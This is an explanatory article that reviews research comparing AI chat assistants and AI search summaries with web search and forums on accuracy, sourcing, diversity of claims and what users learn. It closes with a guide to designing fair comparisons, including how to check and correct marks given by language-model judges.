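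Propaganda is an extreme test, but AI Overviews have a sourcing problem on other subjects too. NPR cites researchers at Washington University in St. Louis who found that the linked pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in the Overviews they examined. A small fraction of the unsupported claims were invented, while the rest lacked citations but were not necessarily false. Google replied that Overviews sometimes combine several pages, but a reader who follows the link to check one of these claims still won't find the evidence there.

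### A test that Google could not fail

Journalism researchers have found much higher error rates in AI search tools. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight tools extracts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, reported that the tools answered more than 60% of 1,600 queries incorrectly. The error rate ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

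ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles but expressed uncertainty in only 15 of its replies, so it gave at least 119 wrong answers without expressing any uncertainty. It never declined to answer. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more right answers than the free ones but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages.

The researchers compared the AI tools with Google, but they chose only extracts for which Google returned the original article among its first three results, so Google's success rate was 100% by design. The test therefore shows that the AI tools failed at a task a search engine could do, but not how much better Google was on news extracts in general.

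The task also suited a search engine, because an index is good at matching an exact string of words, while few people ask a chat assistant to identify a paragraph they already have. Some publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers, so a tool might have had no proper way to find the article. That would excuse failing to answer, but not making up an answer. Columbia Journalism Review notes that the researchers ran each query only once and would probably have got different replies if they had repeated it. Most of these tools now run on newer models, so the figures describe how they performed in early 2025.

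### News errors without a comparator

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published a larger audit. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 replies from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. EBU (2025) reported that 45% of the replies had at least one significant problem, 31% had seriously flawed sourcing, and 20% contained major inaccuracies. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its replies, mainly because of its sourcing.

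Several errors came from old information. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion to the study, reports that ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope in May 2025, after his death. The page it cited correctly named Leo XIV. Copilot said NATO had 30 members and Sweden had not yet joined. It had accurately repeated a 2023 article, but Sweden became the 32nd member in 2024.

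A search engine could have returned the same article about NATO, and the reader might or might not have noticed its date. The EBU study evaluated only the four assistants, so it doesn't show which source would have served that reader better.

If the same markers had also judged the first search result for each question, the assistants would have been 15 percentage points worse than search if 30% of those results had a significant problem, and 15 points better if 60% did. An error rate without a comparator, such as the Purdue study's 52%, can show that a source needs checking, but not how it compares with another source.

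On BBC-specific news questions, 51% of replies had significant problems in a February 2025 BBC study, compared with 37% in the later audit, according to ASIS International, an association for security professionals. The broadcasters had relevant expertise, although they compete with chat assistants for readers and have an interest in showing that the assistants handle news badly.

### How many different claims a reader meets

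Shah and Bender had warned that one smooth reply would hide the variety of the web. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) tested this warning in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, using 27 language models and 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. They gave the models 200 differently worded requests about each topic, split the replies into about 70 million separate claims, and grouped claims that meant the same thing. For comparison, they split and grouped the claims in up to 40 pages from a Google search on each topic.

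Their measure comes from ecology, where it describes the variety of species in a sample:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i. If a source makes four different claims equally often, D is 4. If one of the four takes up 70% of the output and the others 10% each, D falls to about 2.6, because most of the output repeats one claim. A source with twice the score is in effect twice as varied.

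Search was about 19% more varied than GPT-5, the most varied model, with average scores of 3,110 and 2,621. The true gap is probably wider, because the researchers had too few web pages to capture all the claims a search could find. Models have become more varied over the past three years, and retrieval raised their scores considerably. Larger models scored lower than smaller ones on average, perhaps because they memorise standard wording more thoroughly.

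The comparison measures the range of claims that many people would encounter collectively. Someone who opens only the first search result reads one page instead of 40, and may see fewer claims than a long GPT-5 reply contains. The score also includes claims whether or not they are true. If one page blames Ukraine for what happened to the monastery and another blames Russia, they add two claims, so propaganda raises the web's score. Wright and colleagues say variety needs to be considered alongside accuracy and relevance.

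Even without false claims, chatbots' answers can be too narrow. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) considered only valid answers, explanations and lines of reasoning, and found that leading models often returned to a few standard ones where many were available. This matters little to someone who wants the date of a treaty, but more to a student who wants to know why historians disagree about the treaty.

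### Why the winner changes

The studies disagree partly because they asked different kinds of questions. Language models are well suited to questions about medical consensus, since many texts state it and a model can learn it without memorising any particular page. A search index is suited to looking up an extract from a single news article. For services such as home care, the top search result may come from a company that sells them. Luu's small test likewise found that ChatGPT did best on topics where many web pages came from sellers.

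Fresh facts change the result even when the topic stays the same. Imagine a closed-book assistant that is right on 85% of questions about settled facts and 10% of questions about recent ones, and a search engine that is right on 75% of both. If s is the share of questions about recent facts, the two are level when

0.85 × (1 − s) + 0.10 × s = 0.75

which gives s ≈ 0.13. The assistant wins if fewer than about 13% of the questions are about recent facts, and the search engine wins if more are. Two honest testers could therefore reach opposite verdicts with the same products. If retrieval raises the assistant's score on recent questions to 80%, it wins whatever the mix.

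Retrieval can only do this if good pages exist and the assistant uses them. ChatGPT cited a page that named the right pope and still gave the wrong one. In NPR's test, Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in replies that failed to debunk a story than in those that succeeded. Abu-Fadel describes related research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed but only 76% of the rest. Some of that difference may come from the stories themselves, since fact-checkers choose which ones to examine.

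The language of a question can also affect the answer. NPR mentions a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government when researchers asked in Chinese than in English. NPR's own test used only English. But an assistant can also use sources in languages other than the user's. Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR of conspiracy theories that had been corrected only in Turkish, and said a chatbot found the correction and summarised it in English. An English speaker looking through a page of English links would probably have missed it.

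## Experiments with people looking up answers

Scored tests don't measure how people ask questions or use the answers. A chat assistant capable of answering a question correctly may fail to do so because the user left out a necessary detail. It may also give the right answer alongside two wrong ones, and the user may pick a wrong one. But a user who doubts a false answer and looks further can still find the right one.

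Let a be the share of questions on which a source gives its user the right answer, k the share of those answers that the user accepts, and c the share of wrong answers that the user catches and corrects. The share of users who end up right is then

a × k + (1 − a) × c

Suppose a chat assistant gives the right answer 95% of the time, but its users accept only 60% of the right answers and correct none of the wrong ones. They end up with the right answer 57% of the time. If a search engine initially leads people to the right answer 75% of the time, and they accept 90% of the right answers and correct half of the wrong ones, they end up with the right answer 80% of the time.

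Experimenters can measure this final share directly by giving everyone the same task, randomly assigning the tool each person uses, and marking the final answers against the same key. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, whereas people who chose chat themselves might be more skilled or have easier questions. Because researchers mark what the searcher concludes, they also don't have to decide which part of a results page counts as the search engine's answer.

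### Choosing a delivery car in 2023

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment of this kind from Microsoft Research. The researchers asked 90 Americans to imagine running a city delivery service and choose between two SUVs. The better choice was the SUV with more cargo space for its length. They randomly assigned 51 people to use a tool built on GPT-3.5. The tool answered without looking anything up and could not hold a conversation. The others used a search tool that returned links from Bing.

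Everyone made five choices. The first four were between popular cars that GPT-3.5 usually handled well. For the fifth, the researchers picked the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, which GPT-3.5 often got wrong. The model tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomier car look like the smaller one.

| | Search engine | GPT-3.5 tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
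| Average queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Right on the four routine choices | 92% | 95% |
| Right on the fifth choice | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, from 1 to 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The difference on the routine choices could easily be due to chance. On the fifth choice, 27 of the 51 GPT-3.5 users chose the wrong car. All of them had received a wrong answer, and nobody who saw the implausibly small cargo figure asked for it again. The programmers in the Purdue study missed 39% of wrong answers even though they knew their job was to judge correctness. The car buyers had no such warning, and rated their results just as reliable as the search users rated theirs.

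How people asked also mattered. Of the 30 who sent a single query, 23 got a wrong answer, mostly after pasting in the task's instructions. The 11 who sent at least four queries all got correct answers, probably because they asked for each measurement separately.

The researchers chose a car that would lead GPT-3.5 to make mistakes, so the 47% doesn't measure how often it misled shoppers in general. Suppose one choice in 20 were this difficult and the tools did equally well on the rest. Over 100 choices, the GPT-3.5 users would make about 2.3 more mistakes (5 × 0.46) and save about three hours (100 × 1.8 minutes). The time saved may be worth the extra mistakes for someone comparing cars, but not for someone looking up drug doses.

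The accuracy figures are out of date, because current models can answer far more factual questions and many chat assistants would look up the car's measurements on the web. But they could still pick the wrong one of two published cargo figures, and a user who asked only once would probably not notice.

### Highlighting doubtful figures

Spatharioti and colleagues then tested whether a warning would make people check. They gave 120 people a similar tool built on GPT-3, which, unlike GPT-3.5, showed the probability it had assigned to each piece of text. For one group, the tool highlighted measurements in red if their probability was 50% or less and in green otherwise. A second group saw only the red highlighting, and a third saw none.

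On the choice the model tended to get wrong, 26% of people without highlighting chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colors. The warnings worked mainly by prompting people to ask again. People without highlighting averaged 2.2 queries on this choice, compared with 3.0 and 3.6 in the other groups.

The experiment tested the warnings under favorable conditions. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the difficult choice, so the red marks matched the errors unusually well, and anyone who asked again was likely to get the right figure. In ordinary use, a model can assign high confidence to a false figure or repeat the same mistake. Even in the experiment, more than 40% of the people who saw warnings chose the wrong car.

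More recent interviews suggest that people would use such signals much as the car buyers did. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants described confidence indicators as a cue for what to check. But they disagreed about what a chatbot's "confidence" meant, and many wanted sources as well.

### Ten medical scenarios

The largest gap between the answers models gave on their own and the conclusions their users reached comes from an Oxford experiment. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, had 1,298 people in the UK judge medical scenarios as if they were the patient. The team released the study in April 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published it in February 2026.

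Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the web before answering), or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

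The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models without any user.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition came up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User named a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
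| User chose the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition (successes divided by failures) were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users succeeded, their odds were 0.5, so the control group's were 0.88, a success rate of about 47%.

The researchers found no detectable difference between the groups in deciding where to seek care. Only 43% of all responses were right, and every group tended to underestimate how serious the scenario was. Bean and colleagues go further on the Oxford team's web page, writing that people are "better off using online searches or our own judgment". The results support this for naming conditions, but not for deciding where to seek care.

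Users may not have noticed that the chatbot had failed to help. Those who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical purposes.

### Where the information went missing

Much of the loss happened before the model had the information it needed to answer properly. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One participant given the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

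In another case, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the second mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Emergency care was right, because the scenario described bleeding around the brain. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme example of inconsistency, although the two descriptions differed in an important detail. The model should have asked the first person whether the headache came on suddenly.

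Models also made mistakes of their own. One recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and then "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency line, although the participants were in the UK.

The rest of the loss came after the model had made its suggestions. GPT-4o suggested a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of users named one, so at most about half of the users who were given a relevant condition included it in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Users named an average of 1.33, of which 39% were right, so they picked out the right suggestions only slightly better than chance.

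The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one relevant condition, so a model that listed several would have had more chances to be right than a person who named one or two. This affects the comparison between chatbot users and the control group less, since both groups were people answering the same question.

More medical knowledge would do little to close the gap, because all three models already named a relevant condition more than 90% of the time when given the full scenario. Web access was not enough either, since users of Command R+, which had it, did no better than users of the other models. An assistant that asked better questions might help more. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what patients say and the organized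 case description a model needs. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis for 66 patients.

In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people compared a chatbot designed to ask for missing context with the model it was built from, and preferred the chatbot. The study measured preferences, so it does not show that the chatbot helped them make better decisions.

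People with medical training may also lose less information, because they know which symptoms matter and can recognise a plausible diagnosis. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those who had a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% in the control group. The trial shows that a model can greatly help medical students, but not that it would do the same for the general public.

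### Equal learning about politics

Other experiments have found that chatbots and search engines leave people about equally well informed. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, tested 1,147 people in the UK for the government's AI Security Institute. Participants rated how much they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each then researched two of the four topics with a search engine or with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and rated the statements again.

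Doing research made people better at separating true statements from false ones, by nearly the same amount whether they used chat or search. The estimated gain was 0.26. The estimated difference between the two groups was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. Chat users took about 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for search users.

The evidence for equality is weaker than Luettgau and colleagues suggest. They decided in advance which differences would be too small to matter, and they note that the plausible range covers all of them. But to show that two tools are equivalent, the plausible range normally has to fit inside the band of negligible differences. Compared with a gain of 0.26, a difference of −0.09 would mean that chat users learned about a third less. The study rules out a large disadvantage for chat, but not a moderate one.

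In a separate trial with 1,711 people, GPT-4o had much the same effect on beliefs when the researchers told it to be persuasive or to support the user's existing beliefs. This is reassuring about short sessions on familiar topics, though Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test strongly biased models.

In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey reported a similar result from two American survey experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned about as much as those who used Google and were about as confident, but understood the material better.

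Chat had a clearer advantage in *BallotBot*, a study by Ash, Galletta and Opocher of California voters around the November 2024 election. The study randomly assigned voters to use either a chatbot with access to the official voter guide or an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot's users answered in-depth questions about the ballot measures better and were less overconfident. The study didn't compare the chatbot with a search engine, and the chatbot had a reliable text to draw on, so the result shows how well chat can work when someone has already found a good source.

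### Shallower knowledge from summaries

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, reports seven experiments with 10,462 people. The results supported the prediction that people would learn less deeply from a language model than from web search, even when the core facts were the same. Melumad and Yun argue that people gain deep knowledge by finding sources and putting them together, and that a ready-made summary spares them this work.

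Participants also wrote advice for others based on what they had learned. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article* (2025), 1,501 independent evaluators who did not know where the advice came from rated the advice written after using a language model as less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. Judging what people write after using a model is a better test of what they learned than the Reddit studies, in which blind raters preferred ChatGPT's own answers to people's.

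PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that the participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. People with a stake in the subject might ask a chatbot more questions. The finding also matters less for simple look-ups. Someone checking which version of Git added an option doesn't need a deep understanding of Git.

### Whether people open the links

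Bender argued that AI summaries would discourage people from opening the sources, and experiments now support this. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who installed a browser extension and used Google as usual for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up.

On searches that would normally produce an Overview, people who saw it clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results, compared with 0.61 when the extension removed it. Agarwal and Sen later put the reduction at 39.8%. Links inside the Overviews produced only about 8% of all clicks, too few to make up for the drop. People without Overviews were just as satisfied with their searches and found information just as easily.

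This experiment used people's own searches, which makes it more realistic than the others, but nobody knew the right answers to them, so it can't show whether fewer clicks led to more missed errors. Opening fewer pages is harmless when the summary is right. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment by Kaiser and colleagues in which ChatGPT users visited fewer websites than Google users but did no worse at picking the best of several options. Spatharioti and colleagues found the same on routine choices, and not checking led to worse results only on the difficult one.

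### Invented tasks and changing tools

Most of these experiments used problems that the participants did not have. The people in the Oxford study were paid a flat £2.25 and would not suffer if they chose wrongly. A real patient might describe pain more fully than someone who has only read about it, but might be too frightened to think clearly. It is hard to say whether real patients would do better or worse with a chatbot than the participants did, or whether these differences would affect their use of search engines equally.

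The models also change faster than researchers can publish. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models were already old when *Nature Medicine* published the results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared beginners using the internet alone with beginners who also had chatbots. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models during the experiment, and the researchers added them partway through. This kept the tools current, but it meant that the chatbot group did not use the same models throughout.

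A larger medical trial in China will have some of these problems too. The registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025) describes 6,360 people using either DeepSeek or a search engine to judge 48 short cases, with data collection finished in July 2025. The trial excludes search users who took less than three minutes and DeepSeek users who took less than six. If hasty people make more mistakes, the stricter limit could make DeepSeek look better by removing more of them from its group.

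The search engines used for comparison have changed too. AI summaries were still uncommon when Bean and colleagues ran their study, and Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that most search engines now offer them. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found AI Overviews on about 18% of Google searches in data from spring 2025. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment in early 2026, they appeared on about 42%. The samples differ, but a control group told to "use Google" now clearly gets a good deal of AI-written text.

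AI summaries in the control group's search results can make an experiment understate the difference between chat and a plain page of links. Suppose chat changes people's accuracy by 10 percentage points compared with plain links, and an AI summary has the same effect as chat. If 42% of the control group's searches show a summary, the measured difference shrinks to 5.8 points (10 × 0.58).

Agarwal and Sen solved that problem by removing the summaries, but people don't always stay with the tool they are given. In the same experiment, a third group had to use Google's AI Mode for every search. Many participants dropped out, and many tried to get around the restriction with other browser extensions. Those who remained were probably unusually comfortable with AI, so Agarwal and Sen treat that group's results as exploratory.

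## How to test for a gap in answer quality

Most of the studies described so far left out something that a person choosing between a chatbot and a forum needs to know. The raters who compared ChatGPT with Google on 500 searches had no reference answers, and Kabir and colleagues did a sentence-by-sentence check only of ChatGPT's answers. A fuller test would ask both sources the same real questions, grade all the answers by one standard, and check which errors readers believe.

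NIST, the American standards institute, introduced draft guidelines in January 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on them and comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The network's advice covers tests marked by a program but not studies of how people use a model's answers, so a comparison with a forum needs further steps.

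### Stating the claim

"ChatGPT is less reliable than Stack Overflow" is too vague to test. A testable version is "on questions programmers asked in a particular month, the free version of ChatGPT with web search is wrong more often than the top-voted Stack Overflow reply." The claim has to specify the askers, the month, the product and the measure, because changing any of them could change which source does better.

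The team should write the claim down before collecting any answers. The International Network recommends preregistration, which means agreeing on the methods and objectives in advance. Without it, a team could try several measures and report the one that came out best. If a team tries five unrelated measures and there is no real difference on any of them, there is a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) that at least one will pass the usual test for significance.

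Anyone testing the claim also has to define what counts as the forum's answer. A test that includes only questions with an accepted answer leaves out the questions where the forum failed. A better rule is to set a deadline, such as 24 hours after posting, take the top-voted reply at that point, and count questions with no reply by then as unanswered.

### Choosing the questions

The questions should be a sample of what people really ask, because testers who write their own tend to pick ones they expect a source to fail. Surge AI did this well in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, when it compared Google with Bing. Each of 250 raters took one recent search from their browser history, explained what they had wanted to know, and rated the results. Taking one search per person avoids the problem in the company's later ChatGPT test, where each rater supplied five.

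The explanation helps because short queries can be ambiguous. One rater had searched for "what is message blocking on iphone" after receiving a puzzling automatic message. Two of Google's first three results explained how to block other people. A marker who saw only the query might have thought those results relevant.

Click records are a poor measure of answer quality. Surge AI points out that people may click on a result because they mistake it for the one they need, and may not click if the results page already shows the answer.

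The team should ask each participant for their most recent question, whichever tool they used, because search histories now miss the questions people take straight to a chat assistant, and forum archives contain only the questions people posted. The team can add questions on rare but dangerous subjects, as long as it gives them less weight in the overall score.

Testers should include questions from before and after the model's training data ends, because the model may have learned the older ones together with their answers. To rule this out, *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) used 50 medical cases that a journal published after the tested models' training data ended. Testers should report results for the two groups separately, because the older questions show how the assistant handles familiar problems and the newer ones show how it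 handles new topics, such as a recent software release.

An assistant that can search the web may find even a newer question on Stack Overflow and repeat the top answer. The test would then compare the forum's answer with a copy of it. The team can avoid this by asking the assistant as soon as somebody posts the question, before anyone has replied. Alternatively, the team can allow copying, since ordinary users would get the copied answer too, but it should then save the links and report those cases separately.

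### Collecting the answers

When testing the chat assistant, the team should record the date, the exact model, whether web search was on, and how much reasoning the model did before replying. Companies change their products often, and the International Network warns that different providers may run the same model with significantly different capabilities. The team should also save a copy of each forum page, because people edit their posts.

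Testers should give the assistant each question in the asker's own words. In the health study described earlier, a long expert introduction raised ChatGPT's score by 14 points on one set of questions. A team that wants to improve its instructions to the assistant should do so on questions that aren't in the test. Otherwise the instructions may work well on the test questions but on few others.

A chat assistant can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, so the team should ask each question several times, each in a new conversation. Miller (2024) calculates in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that collecting four replies per question instead of one halves the variance of the model's score, a measure of its statistical noise, when questions range evenly from ones the model always gets wrong to ones it always gets right. In that case, no number of replies can cut the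 variance by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from which questions the team happened to choose. After a few replies per question, it is better to add more questions.

The score for each question should be the average over the replies. Some researchers use a majority vote instead, but this can hide errors that users would see. If three of five replies are right, the question counts as correct, even though two users in five would have got a wrong answer. Miller also advises against lowering a model's "temperature", which controls how random its replies are, just to get steadier results. Lowering it changes the behavior that the team wants to measure.

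### Marking both sides

Markers who know where an answer came from may judge it by the source's reputation. The team should remove names, votes and other clues, put all answers in the same plain format, and show them in random order. Markers may still recognise a chatbot's style, so they should also guess the source of each answer to test how well the sources were hidden.

Length is harder to hide, so the team should also check whether the result holds among pairs of similar length.

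At least two experts should independently mark every answer from both sources. Rather than rely on their impressions alone, they should check each answer against evidence that comes from neither source, for example by running the code or reading the official documentation. In its Google test, Surge AI discussed a search for the age of Tim Lee, a video blogger, and mistook a Wikipedia page about another Tim Lee for his. Readers had to point out the error.

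For each answer, the experts should record more than right or wrong:

- **Abstention.** "I don't know" and an unanswered forum question both leave the asker without an answer, but neither gives them a false one. Recording them separately also lets readers apply a penalty for wrong answers.
- **Severity.** A wrong drug dose matters more than a wrong comma in a citation. The experts should agree on a scale before they see any answers, and the report should give the number of dangerous errors as well as the average.
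- **Stated confidence.** The experts should note whether the answer expresses doubt about the point that decides whether it is right. The team can then see whether hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones.

The team should also publish how often the experts agreed before they discussed their marks. If they often disagreed, a small gap between the sources may depend on whose marks the team used. Low agreement can also mean that the instructions need revising. Kabir and colleagues raised their agreement by clarifying and merging labels, which cut the list from 24 labels to 19.

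### Language models as markers

Expert marking in the Purdue study took about 25 minutes per answer. At that rate, a single expert would need 1,000 hours to mark one forum answer and five chatbot replies to each of 400 questions. Because expert marking takes so long, many teams have a language model do it instead.

Agreement between such markers and experts varies widely. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) gives agreement rates from 13 studies, ranging from 66% to 96% with a median of 83%. Some of the best results come from tasks with detailed criteria. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), an automated marker checked replies criterion by criterion. Its kappa with the majority of three physicians was 0.86, while individual physicians averaged 0.81 in a similar comparison with their colleagues. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish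 Medical Exams* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.65 between a model and medical experts on open-ended exam questions.

Buckley and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as markers on five kinds of clinical task. On at least one kind of task, each model agreed with physicians less well than physicians agreed with one another. On one set of diagnostic cases, the same answers received an average score of 57% from Claude, 59% from GPT-5 and 74% from Gemini. Changing the marker could therefore change a score by more than the gap that many studies are designed to measure. A small model improved considerably after training on between 2 and 46 physician-scored cases per task, so even a modest amount of expert marking can help considerably.

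Anyone who claims that a model "agrees with humans" should specify which group of people they mean. Diya Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries that both experts and online crowdworkers had rated. One model's scores correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.43 to 0.61, but with the crowdworkers' ratings at only 0.03 to 0.07.

Features unrelated to accuracy also affect how language models judge answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with formatting such as headings and bullet points. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the models chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. Three of the five models also preferred longer answers. Chat assistants often use such formatting, so a model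 judge could unfairly favor them over a forum.

Hiding the source of an answer seems worthwhile for machine markers as well as for people, because a label can change the score. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models rate sets of story ideas from 1 to 7. The same set scored about 0.3 to 0.6 points higher when the researchers told a model that it had made the selection than when they said another model had. Without labels, the models showed no overall preference for their own selections. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) likewise found no strong preference for documents rewritten by a language model over the human originals, though the marker in that study judged relevance, not truth.

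A machine marker needs a reference answer, but a reference answer can be incomplete. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), models that mark without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit, while models that rely only on the reference miss correct answers it omits. A second marker from another company is a useful check. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) used two markers to estimate how much misleading details in economics questions reduced models' accuracy, and the estimates were 15.0 and 15.2 percentage points. But two markers may make the same mistake, so the team still needs experts to check some of the marks.

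High agreement can also hide errors that mostly go the same way. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model marking answers to legal questions agreed with people on 88% of them. It wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted only 0.9%. People judged 72% of the answers correct and the model only 62%, so the model's marks made the tested system look about 10 points worse.

### Correcting a machine's marks

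*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction for this. Experts mark a sample of the answers, which shows how often the machine passes right answers and how often it fails wrong ones. If these shares are r and w, and the machine passes a share m of all answers, then

true share right = (m + w − 1) / (r + w − 1)

The team has to estimate r and w separately for each source. Suppose a machine is easily impressed by a chatbot's fluent errors and fails some correct forum answers because they are brief. These numbers are invented:

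| | Chatbot | Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are really right | 80% | 85% |
| Right answers the machine passes (r) | 98% | 90% |
| Wrong answers the machine fails (w) | 60% | 90% |
| All answers the machine passes (m) | 86.4% | 78% |

The machine scores the chatbot higher, although the forum is more accurate. The formula recovers the chatbot's true score, (0.864 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.80, and also recovers the forum's with the forum's own r and w. But if the experts check only the chatbot's replies, and the team uses the chatbot's r and w for both sources, the forum's corrected score is (0.78 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.58, or about 66%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 78%.

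Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this when comparing two models on exam questions. Using the same correction for both models gave a confident result in favor of the less accurate one. Fiedler also warns that the formula becomes unstable when r + w − 1 is small, which happens when the machine can hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In that case, the experts may have to mark the answers themselves.

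Many studies skip such checks. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) calls the lack of bias testing the most significant gap in the methods it examined. Among the studies that involved people, the median number was three people.

### A worked example with 400 questions

Suppose a team has put 400 questions to a forum and a chatbot, and experts have marked one answer from each source to every question. The numbers are again invented:

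| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum right | 300 | 40 | 340 |
| Forum wrong | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 320 | 80 | 400 |

The forum is right on 85% of the questions and the chatbot on 80%. To see whether the 5-point gap could be luck, the team can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the 60 questions that split the two sources. The other 340 don't help to show which source is better, because both sources were right or both were wrong. If the sources were equally good, each should win about 30 of the 60. With b wins for the forum and c for the chatbot, the test gives

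χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 20)² / 60 ≈ 6.7

If the sources were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 1 in 100 tests (p ≈ 0.01). For right-or-wrong marks, this is the same calculation as the sign test used earlier for Surge AI's results, except that z is squared.

A team that looked only at the totals might treat them as coming from two unrelated sets of 400 questions. The usual formula for that case gives

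z = (0.85 − 0.80) / √(0.825 × 0.175 × (1/400 + 1/400)) ≈ 1.86

Here p is about 0.06, so the team would probably report no significant difference. The data and the 5-point gap are the same in both calculations.

The paired comparison, in which both sources answer the same questions, is more precise because some questions are hard for everyone. If each source answers a different set, one might get more of the hard questions by chance, and the test has to allow for that.

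The benefit depends on how much the sources' mistakes overlap. If the chatbot's errors were unrelated to the forum's, the same totals would typically come from 272 questions that both got right, 68 that only the forum got right, 48 that only the chatbot got right, and 12 that neither did. The forum would still have 20 more wins, but out of 116 split questions. McNemar's test would then give χ² ≈ 3.4 and p ≈ 0.06, about the same as the test for separate samples. In the example, the overlap roughly halves the variance of the measured gap, so two separate samples would need about 780 questions each to be as precise.

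The team should report the size of the gap along with the p-value. The true gap is plausibly between about 1 and 9 percentage points, so the forum's advantage could be trivial or substantial.

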